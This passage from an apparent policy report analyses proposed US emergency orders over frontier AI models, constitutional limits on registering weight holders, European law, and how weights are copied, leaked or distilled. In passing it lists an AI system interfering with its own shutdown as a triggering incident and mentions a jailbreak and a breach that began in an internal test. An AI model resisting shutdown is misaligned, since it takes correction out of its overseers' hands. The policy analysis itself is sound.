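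Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on a hypothetical company, Tidewell, on 1 March. Before doing so, the secretary must normally give Tidewell notice and a chance to fix the problem, but may skip this step if the danger is too imminent. Tidewell has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it waits until the last day, the secretary must decide by 10 April. At the hearing, the secretary must show adequate evidence for the order, but an officer the secretary chooses may preside.

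The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order, which requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order issued on 14 April would last 90 days, until 13 July. The secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

Tidewell could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. No court could review the provisional order before a final one was issued, except to hear a claim that the statute or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional.

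Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day. If Tidewell ignored the provisional order for its full 45 days, it could owe $450 million for a single continuing violation. Wilful violators could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The order would bind Tidewell, its affiliates, and the successors and assigns of both, so Tidewell could not avoid it by selling the model to a new company. It would also bind anyone else who has actual notice of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the forbidden activity. This scope closely follows the federal rule on who must obey a court injunction.

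Under the bill, an order also covers any model made by altering the named model's weights, unless the order provides otherwise. Such alterations include fine-tuning, merging with another model, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save space. The order covers models trained substantially on the named model's outputs only if they are developed after it is served. If a rival finished distilling Tidewell's model in February, the March order would not cover the resulting model. The secretary could still name that model in a separate order if the rival was itself a frontier developer.

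### The AI Kill Switch Act

A second U.S. House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use that ability after a listed incident, such as a system interfering with its own shutdown or unintentionally killing ten people.

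The bill applies to systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. At $2 per chip-hour and the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If prices halved, the threshold would rise to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security |
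| When | A catastrophe is present or impending | After a listed incident |
| Who can receive it | Any frontier developer | A company that offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| How long it lasts | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No limit stated |
| First challenge | A hearing in the Commerce Department | A petition within 48 hours, with a decision due in five days |
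| Court review | District court, after a final order | Appeals court, on a petition within 60 days of the order |
| Largest civil penalty | $10 million a day per violation | $20 million a day |
| Derived models | Covered unless the order provides otherwise | No provision |

The Kill Switch bill is better because it would make the government verify that a company had shut a system down, and because a company could go to court without waiting for a second order. Its weaknesses are that officials would have to wait for an incident and that it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which prompted it, because the breach began in an internal test.

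Members of Congress introduced both bills on 23 July 2026, and neither has become law. The Kill Switch bill is with the House Homeland Security Committee, and its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. The FRONTIER Act is with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, but the full text was still unreleased ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

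Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for safety rules on frontier models but warns that their scope and timing are uncertain because a Republican president can veto what they pass.

### A copy held by someone unknown

Suppose a student has already stolen a copy of the weights and is running it on a rented server when the order reaches Tidewell on 1 March. Nobody knows the student's name. Other people hold copies with Tidewell's permission.

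| Who has a copy | Would the FRONTIER Act order bind them? |
|---|---|
| Tidewell | Yes |
| A company that buys Tidewell's AI business in April | Yes, as a successor |
| A cloud company that knows of the order and keeps running the model for Tidewell | Yes, because it acts in concert with Tidewell |
| A medical software firm that runs its own fine-tuned copy under licence | Uncertain: the order covers its model, but the firm may be acting independently |
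| The student | Almost certainly not |

The order binds people, not weights, so it does not cover the student, who is neither Tidewell's affiliate nor its partner, even though the student's copy has the same weights as the model named in the order. Reading about the order in a newspaper would give the student actual notice, but it would not put the student in concert with Tidewell. American courts have long limited injunctions in this way. In *Alemite Manufacturing Corp. v. Staff* (1930), Judge Learned Hand held that a court cannot forbid the independent acts of someone who was not a party to the case.

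The secretary could not send the student a separate order either, because the power applies only to frontier developers and the student has trained nothing. The company that rents out the server is helping the student, not Tidewell, so the order does not bind it even if it finds out what it is hosting.

The order could still make Tidewell turn off its own service, and Tidewell's cloud company would have to stop too. This would prevent further distillation through the API. But if the danger came from the student's copy, the order would leave that copy running and shut down all the others. It could make matters worse if it stopped Tidewell's engineers from using the model to study what the stolen copy can do. The bill lets the secretary exempt particular uses, and this one should be exempt.

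Officials need a name to reach the student. The Kill Switch bill would let the Department of Homeland Security issue subpoenas, and the department might use one to ask hosting companies which customer was running the model. Once officials knew who the student was, they could rely on ordinary criminal law, and the emergency order would add little.

If Tidewell had published the weights itself, there could be thousands of such holders. Maldonado therefore concludes that any required evaluation of an open-weight model should happen before release.

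### Power over a named company

An emergency order has to name somebody, so the official who signs it can use it to punish a critic or help a friend. In February and March 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use Claude, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck the measures down as unconstitutional. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's supporting record "slim". She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

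The ruling did not concern the June letter, which came from a different department under a different law. But Hegseth publicly celebrated that letter, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank that frequently criticizes Trump, gives hypothetical examples of what a less scrupulous official could do with the same discretion, such as giving one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a rival of a company in which the president's family had invested. The think tank concedes that the June action may have been legitimate.

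Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026), and that no review by other departments was necessary. His defence would be stronger if the department had published its evaluation. According to Anthropic, the department's own testing centre agreed that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

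There is also some evidence that the government was not singling out Anthropic. In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to officials "picking the customers". The request makes a personal vendetta against Anthropic somewhat less likely, but OpenAI's compliance suggests that, after the letter to Anthropic, the government could get a developer to limit a launch just by asking. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not cooperate.

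Few people in this argument would deny the government this power entirely. Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. Maldonado would also require the government to show, before it restricts an American model, that open-weight or foreign models don't already have the same capability. The government would have had difficulty showing this in June if Anthropic's comparisons were right.

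The FRONTIER Act would have required Lutnick to do more than he did. He would have had to set out a preliminary basis for the order, send it to Congress within three days and defend it at a hearing if Anthropic asked for one. A jailbreak that finds minor software flaws is also far less serious than 50 deaths. But the June controls lasted 18 days, well within the 45 that the bill allows for a provisional order, so they could have ended before any court could review them. The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the statute and to the secretary's authority, but it is doubtful whether it covers a claim that a particular order was revenge for a company's speech.

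The bill is written to keep officials from bypassing it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes section 8 as the exclusive means of restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter cited a different ground, the risk of military-intelligence use, so a future secretary could argue that export controls remain available. Congress could close that gap by applying the same procedure to any federal order that withdraws a model from the public. It could also let a judge hear, within a week, a request to suspend a provisional order, which would be a small burden on the government if its evidence was good.

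## Rights that limit compelled registration

A court may refuse to enforce a registration order that violates a constitutional right, even if a statute clearly authorises the order. OpenAI would have few constitutional grounds for withholding its address from New York, but a student with a stolen copy of a model's weights would have a much stronger objection, because registering the copy would mean confessing to a crime.

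### When a form amounts to a confession

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from making people testify against themselves in a criminal case. Courts apply this privilege to written forms as well as courtroom testimony.

The leading case on registration is *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965). A 1950 law required members of the Communist Party to register with the attorney general if the party itself did not. Two members, Albertson and Proctor, refused, although they risked five years in prison. The Supreme Court set aside the orders against them because anyone who signed the form admitted to being a member, and prosecutors could use that admission under other laws against communists.

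The Court said that prosecutors could still use the fact of registration as a lead, even though, as the government pointed out, the law already barred them from using it as evidence. The Court also rejected the government's argument that the admission was harmless because a federal board had already found both men to be members. It reasoned that the privilege does not depend on what officials already know, and it doubted that the information was useless when the penalty for withholding it was so severe.

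The Supreme Court's *Haynes v. United States* (1968) extended this reasoning to guns. Federal law required people to register weapons such as machine guns and short-barrelled shotguns, but it excused those who had obeyed its rules on making, importing and transferring them. The duty therefore fell almost entirely on people who had broken the law. The Court held that such a person could refuse to register and rely on the privilege as a full defence. *Marchetti v. United States*, decided the same day, gave gamblers the same defence.

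Many ordinary forms can also help prosecutors, and the Court has been unwilling to let people ignore every such form. In 1927 it upheld the conviction of a bootlegger who had filed no tax return. *California v. Byers* (1971) concerned a driver who overtook another car illegally, caused an accident and left without giving his name. Four justices thought the duty to stop and identify oneself was acceptable because it applied to millions of drivers, most of whom had committed no crime. They considered a name and address essentially neutral information.

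Justice John Harlan supplied the fifth vote, but he thought the driver's risk of prosecution was real. He accepted the reporting duty because its purpose was to make drivers pay for damage, the state could not achieve this without self-reporting, and the driver had to disclose very little. *Byers* is therefore good authority for a short form with a civil purpose, but weaker for a long questionnaire that officials intend to pass to the police.

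### Companies have no privilege

Tidewell cannot use any of these arguments. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), Randy Braswell had put his equipment business into two companies that he alone controlled, and a grand jury demanded their records. He argued that handing them over would be admitting that they existed, that he had them and that they were genuine. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4 because he held the records on the companies' behalf. If he had run the business in his own name, he could have tried to show that handing them over would incriminate him.

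In a brief to the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice (2019) cited a lower court's decision that limited liability companies have no privilege against self-incrimination either. A thief who transfers stolen weights to a newly formed company may therefore have less protection than one who keeps them personally.

New York can demand Tidewell's share register even if it contains evidence of fraud. Ruth Amadi, who keeps the register, cannot withhold it to protect herself, although prosecutors may not tell a jury that she handed it over. She has more protection if officials want her to answer questions. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that a union officer did not have to testify about where missing records were, because his answers could incriminate him. Tidewell would then have to find someone else who could answer without self-incrimination.

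Justice Anthony Kennedy argued in his dissent in *Braswell* that the majority relied on a fiction, since a human being has to gather the documents and hand them over. The best reply is that Braswell chose to do business through companies and accepted the rules that came with them. The majority also feared that letting people in his position refuse to produce company records would make white-collar crime much harder to prosecute. It left open whether the rule applies when a company has only one officer and employee, since a jury would easily guess who had produced its papers.

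### Ordering a thief to register

Imagine that Congress orders everyone who holds a copy of Tidewell's model to register within 30 days. They must give their name and address, say where the file is and explain how they got it. Tidewell has never published the weights, but a student has stolen a copy.

Knowingly possessing a stolen trade secret can be a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Tidewell's licensed partners would not incriminate themselves by registering. If the law excuses them because Tidewell already reports who they are, the duty falls almost entirely on people who stole the file or received it from thieves. This is very close to *Haynes*, so the student could refuse to register and would have a full defence if charged for refusing. The government could still prosecute the theft using other evidence, such as Tidewell's server logs.

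The student's claim would be weaker under a law that covered every frontier model, including open-weight ones. If 50,000 people had lawfully downloaded such models, a court might well see the duty to register as a neutral rule for a large group, as in *Byers*. The student would probably have to give a name and address. But saying which model the student holds, or where the file came from, would amount to a confession. The student could object to those questions on the form, as the Court suggested the bootlegger should have done on his tax return. Without the answers, officials would have no reason to investigate the student rather than any of the 50,000 lawful registrants.

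Congress avoided this problem for guns in 1968 through the U.S. Code's *Restrictive use of information* section, which bars prosecutors from using a person's registration "directly or indirectly" as evidence of an earlier or simultaneous offence. According to a note in the U.S. Code (2011), Congress also gave people with unregistered weapons 30 days to register them under similar protection.

The Supreme Court upheld the amended gun law in *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about unregistered hand grenades. Justice William Douglas relied partly on the law's bar against using filings as evidence. He also relied on the fact that the law made the lawful maker or seller file the form instead of the buyer, and on officials' statement that in practice they did not share filings with other law enforcement agencies. Neither point would help defend a register of stolen weights. A year later,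 in *Kastigar v. United States*, the Court held more generally that the government may compel testimony if prosecutors can use neither the testimony nor anything they learn from it.

Suppose Congress adds a bar of that strength to the law on Tidewell's model. The student stole the weights in March and registers on 10 June. The effects would be as follows:

- Prosecutors could not use the form to prove the March theft, or use the address on it to find other evidence of the theft.
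- They could still convict the student of the theft with server logs that they had collected in May, but they would have to prove that this evidence did not come from the form.
- They could prosecute the student for selling a copy in July. Douglas wrote that the privilege does not provide "insulation for a career of crime about to be launched".
- If the student did not register at all, the privilege would no longer be a defence to that charge.

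It is less clear what happens on 11 June, when the student still has the file. In a separate opinion in *Freed*, Justice William Brennan treated possession as one continuing act. On that view, the protection might last as long as the student kept the copy, which Congress would hardly want. Congress could avoid this by protecting only people who hand over the copy within the 30 days.

The government would gain the location of a stolen copy but might lose its case against the thief. That could be a good bargain if the model is dangerous and officials don't know where the copy is. But a student who is confident that nobody suspects anything has little reason to accept it.

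### Anonymity and association

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech includes an author's decision to remain anonymous. An author may fear retaliation or want readers to judge the argument without knowing who wrote it.

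A programmer who publishes a model under a pseudonym could make a similar claim, if publishing a model counts as speech. The best reply is that a confidential filing is much less intrusive than a name on a leaflet. In 1999 the Court struck down a Colorado rule requiring people to wear name badges while collecting signatures for a ballot petition. It contrasted the badges with a sworn statement that the collectors filed afterwards, which did not expose them to angry strangers while they collected signatures.

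People who download a model could cite a different precedent. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. People might have been afraid to put their names on such a request. If model weights count as information, a law that made people identify themselves to the government before downloading them would raise a similar concern.

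The right of association can also limit a state's power to demand names. California required charities to send the state the names and addresses of their major donors. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. It held that a state must have an important interest in such information and must tailor its demand narrowly to that interest. California collected donors' names from nearly all of about 60,000 charities each year but rarely used them to start an investigation. The state had promised to keep the names confidential, yet the foundation found almost 2,000 of the donor forms on the state's website.

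An investor in Anthropic has a weaker claim against disclosure than a donor to a controversial charity, because investors usually buy shares to make money rather than to support a cause. New York's list also covers only a few dozen companies. Still, a developer could fairly ask why the state needs the names of people who sold their shares four years ago. New York would have a better answer if its officials used the list, for example to check for foreign investors, instead of just storing it.

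A nonprofit that trains open-weight models with donated money could rely on *Bonta* directly if a state demanded its donors' names. New York's statute avoids this conflict because it requires disclosure only of owners.

### What a company can be made to say

A law that makes a company publish a statement can violate the First Amendment even if the company has no wish to be anonymous. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts may apply:

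| Test | What the government has to show |
|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, which is rarely possible |
| *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without requiring more than necessary |
| *Zauderer*, for some commercial disclosures | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

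A requirement to disclose a company's name and address would probably pass the easiest of these tests, but opinions are harder to compel. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states blocked a law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies take positions on controversial political subjects.

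An AI case is now before the same court. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law on 4 March 2026, and xAI appealed. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because he found that they informed actual or potential customers (passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the one that is easier for the state to meet, and Sokhansanj and Arnold note his warning that xAI might still win later.

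If xAI wins, the public safety reports that New York and California require will be more vulnerable to legal challenge than New York's ownership register. The reports require a developer to make judgments about catastrophic risk, while the register contains facts filed with an office that may not publish them.

### Are model weights speech?

If model weights are not speech, a state has much more freedom to make people register before publishing or downloading them. No court seems to have decided whether weights are speech. Lawyers usually begin with two cases about encryption from when the US government restricted its export.

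Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it, but the State Department refused permission. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that his source code, the human-readable version of a program, was speech because cryptographers used it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never did, so the opinion has no legal force.

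In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is speech, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. That ruling stands, but it allows the government to regulate what code does if the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and goes no further than necessary.

A ruling from February 2026 is less favourable to publishers. New Jersey had made it a crime to give files for 3D-printing guns to residents who were not licensed or registered as manufacturers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. She rejected the comparison with music because a score cannot by itself make a machine do anything.

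To decide whether code is speech, Krause's court will look at the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. The court did not decide whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files did, and it had declined a chance to add the details.

Weights do poorly on this test. The 320 billion numbers in GLM-5.3-Flash mean nothing to a person who reads them, and most people who download them want to run them on a computer. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights resemble object code more than source code, but concedes that a person might occasionally publish weights to make a point, for example to protest regulation.

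The harder case is a researcher who publishes a small model so that others can study how it works. Some scientists examine weights closely, though they need software to do it. Rozenshtein replies that the main use of weights is still to run a model. But Krause's test depends on the particular use, so the researcher might have a right to share a file that a company has no right to sell to customers. A registration law could avoid most of this dispute by exempting small research models.

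The First Amendment might also give weights some protection because they help to produce speech. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to receive a model's answers and that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and safeguards. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, compares Anthropic, which trains its models on a written statement of values, with a designer whose wedding websites the Supreme Court treated as pure speech.

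These arguments are strongest against an order to change a model's opinions, but they could also apply to a law that made models hard to obtain. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. By that reasoning, a heavy fee on everyone who holds weights could be unconstitutional even if weights, like ink and paper, are not speech. A free, confidential registration requirement would be much easier to defend.

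The federal law on economic sanctions may also protect models, because it bars the president from restricting "informational materials". Harvard Law Review notes that Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, argued that Fable 5 and its answers fell into this category. But the government issued the letter under the export-control statute, which has no such limit.

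The Supreme Court may soon clarify when the First Amendment covers code. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked it to decide whether the amendment covers all communicative code or only code with further signs of expression. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the justices have not yet said whether they will hear the case (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). Even if the company won, anyone claiming First Amendment protection for model weights would still have to show that the weights communicate something.

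### Inspections, fines and subpoenas

Los Angeles once required hotels to keep guest records and show them to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement 5–4 under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The city had to let an owner contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker before it could punish the owner for refusing.

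*Patel* does not affect ordinary filing duties. The hotel owners had not challenged the duty to keep records, and the appeal court that upheld the Corporate Transparency Act did not find routine ownership reports unreasonable. But if New York let inspectors demand Tidewell's training logs on the spot, it would have to give Tidewell a chance to object before fining it. The state could argue that AI is a closely regulated industry, where officials need less permission to inspect, but it would probably lose because the Court had recognised only four such industries, including mines and gun dealers. It would have a better argument in an emergency, such as an ongoing theft of model weights.

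The student has more protection at home, where inspectors normally need a warrant, but mostly loses that protection by renting a server. *Patel* protected hotels rather than their guests, and a hosting company can generally give officials its own customer records without the customer's consent.

Fines raise a separate issue because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to fine a hedge-fund manager for fraud. The ruling cast doubt on hundreds of federal penalties. The Court narrowed that doubt on 4 June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The Federal Communications Commission had fined four phone companies about $196 million in total for mishandling customers' location data. The Court upheld the procedure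 8–1 because nobody has to pay such a fine until the government wins a completely new trial in which a jury is available.

Naming a false owner resembles fraud, so a federal office could therefore fine an AI developer for it if the developer could wait for a jury before paying. A fine for failing to file may not need a jury, because the Court has long made an exception for some duties that did not exist in older law. The procedure the Court approved for phone companies gives little leverage over someone determined to delay, because a company can ignore the fine, which accrues no interest, and wait to see whether the Justice Department sues within five years.

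The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, so it does not apply to New York's fine of $1,000 a day. A developer that wanted a jury would have to rely on New York's own constitution.

Another 2026 ruling helps people who receive state subpoenas. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded donors' names from First Choice, a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, as part of a consumer-protection investigation. On 29 April the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that First Choice could challenge the demand in federal court. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) explains that First Choice did not have to wait for a state court to order compliance, because the demand itself had already harmed its right of association.

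Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* reported that the justices had found the subpoena probably unconstitutional. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) describes a narrower holding, that the organisation had the right to bring its case. An AI nonprofit could use the ruling to go to court quickly if a state demanded its donors' names. Tidewell would find it harder to show that a request for its shareholders' names causes the same kind of harm.

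### European limits

European law gives companies slightly more protection from self-incrimination than American law does. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company under investigation for price-fixing must supply facts and documents but need not give answers that admit the offence. The EU's AI Office could probably make Z.ai state how much computing it used to train a model, but probably could not make it admit that it had deliberately broken the AI Act.

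Individuals have a broader right to silence. In *DB v Consob*, a 2021 case about insider dealing, the Court of Justice held that a person may refuse to answer a regulator if the answers could lead to a punitive fine or a criminal conviction. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court whose rulings also bind the UK, had reached a similar result in *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996). Ernest Saunders, the former head of Guinness, was legally compelled to answer inspectors' questions, and the court held that his trial was unfair because prosecutors read his answers to the jury. It did not extend the right to documents that exist independently of the suspect's will.

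The same court has been more tolerant of short, neutral questions. In *O'Halloran and Francis v United Kingdom* (2007), it let the police require the registered keeper of a speeding car to name the driver. It reasoned that people who keep and drive cars accept certain duties, and that the question was limited. On the same basis, a British law could probably require people who download a powerful open-weight model to give their names. It would be much harder to argue that someone who steals a model's weights has accepted any duties. If the law compelled the thief to explain how he got them, prosecutors probably couldn't use his answer at his criminal trial under *Saunders*.

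The most important European ruling on registers limits who can read them. A 2018 directive required EU countries to let any member of the public see who owned a company. One owner in Luxembourg said this publicity put him at risk of kidnapping when he travelled to dangerous countries. In November 2022, in *WM and Sovim v Luxembourg Business Registers*, the Court of Justice struck down general public access as a serious and unnecessary interference with privacy and the protection of personal data. Governments could still collect the names and use them against money laundering. The court also accepted that journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering have a legitimate interest in seeing them.

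Supporters of open registers reply that outsiders often find false entries that officials miss. That argument supports giving journalists access more strongly than it supports letting everyone see an investor's details. An EU register of AI developers could keep a full list of owners for officials and show it to people with a good reason to see it. A public list of everyone who had downloaded a model would almost certainly be unlawful. Even a confidential list would require strong evidence that officials could not protect the public with less data.

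The table compares a register of a few dozen large companies with one that covers everyone who holds a copy of a frontier model's weights.

| Limit | Register of large companies | Register of everyone who holds weights |
|---|---|---|
| Self-incrimination | None in the US; in the EU, a company need not admit an offence | Strong for thieves, unless prosecutors cannot use the filing |
| Anonymity and association | Weak for investors, strong for donors | Potentially strong, if weights count as speech or information |
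| Compelled statements | Weak for names and owners, stronger for opinions about risk | Weak for a name, stronger for questions about beliefs or purposes |
| Searches | A chance to object before a penalty for refusing an inspection | Usually a warrant to search a home |
| Jury trial | Some federal fines, but not state ones | The same |
| Privacy in the EU | Limits who can see the owners' names | Limits collection as well as access |

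## Weights that can be copied without trace

A register of everyone who holds a frontier model's weights would be almost impossible to keep accurate, even if the courts allowed it. Every copy of the file is identical, so nothing in it distinguishes the developer's copy from a thief's. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a developer can't discover a theft by checking for missing files, the way a laboratory can by counting its vials. And no one can tell by looking at a drive whether it contains a model.

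Copying is also quick. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A 10-gigabit line, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, carries 10^10 bits a second, so the transfer takes

(8 × 10^12) ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. The table applies the same sum to some real models, including two from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The size of Kimi K3 comes from Willison (2026), and that of its successor from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report.

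| Model | File size | 10-gigabit line | 1-gigabit home line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, two bytes per weight | 0.64 terabytes | 9 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| One trillion weights, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Kimi K3, as published | 1.56 terabytes | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, two bytes per weight | 5.6 terabytes | 75 minutes | 12.4 hours |

Network connections rarely sustain full speed, so actual transfers take somewhat longer. But New York will give developers up to 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. At 13 minutes per copy, a thief could make more than 300 copies in that time.

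### Publication, theft, leaks and imitation

Most unknown holders got their copies lawfully, because the developer published the weights. Users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models about 2 billion times in 2026 from Hugging Face alone, according to CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that other people had made more than 300,000 models from Qwen, while the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* counts 151,448 on Hugging Face. Either number is far too many for an office to examine one by one. Lambert and Brand (2026) covered the main open releases by following only about 1,500 models. Officials could plausibly register that many published models, but not everyone who holds a copy.

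Theft is much harder to document. No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights seems to have become public, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, since the victim would still have its files. The closest case involves Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of documents containing Google's AI secrets, but not model weights, to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, almost a year after the uploads ended.

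A leak starts with someone who has permission to hold the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, so it had a list of approved holders, much like a register. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but the files kept circulating, and Meta's list no longer covered everyone who had them. In January 2024 an anonymous user put a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Within days Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that Miqu was an old Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

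Developers can imitate, or distill, a model without a copy of its weights. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford openly built Alpaca for less than $600 by training one of Meta's LLaMA models on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could easily reach.

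The newest accusation is harder to assess. The Manhattan Institute reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. In September 2026 the National Security Agency and other US agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms. The Decoder points out that Kimi K3 was much weaker at cybersecurity and mathematics than at other tasks, which could be a sign of distillation. But a developer could get the same pattern by training less on those subjects. Moonshot also had little time to distill the model. It announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, about five weeks after Fable 5 came out, and Fable 5 had been offline for about half of that time.

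If Kratsios is right, a complete list of everyone with Fable's weights would still omit Moonshot, whose own model has different weights but some of the same abilities. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would apply to some models of this kind, but only when officials know which developer to name.

### What Moonshot can know about its downloaders

Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face on 4 November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026) and is close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that it was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, based on how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) gives a longer estimate of up to nine months for Chinese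 models.

The download counter on the model's page is a poor measure of the number of holders. As Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains, the site counts requests for particular files, by default a small settings file, and collects no information from the user's computer. Requests that only check the file's details, without downloading it, also count. A company whose servers fetch the model every night would add 365 downloads a year, and the counter would miss any copy passed from one colleague to another.

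Publishers on Hugging Face's top plan can buy more detailed logs. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* lists their contents, which include the time, country, and region or city of each download, and a hash of the downloader's user ID, or of their internet address if they have not logged in. Nobody can reverse these hashes, so Moonshot could estimate how many separate accounts had downloaded the model but could not name their owners.

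Hugging Face may be able to match an account to an email address, and a court could order it to try. But an email address is not a verified identity, and an internet address may lead only to a university or a café. Employers may not know much more. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* describes a page that shows an organisation how much data each member has downloaded, but not which files.

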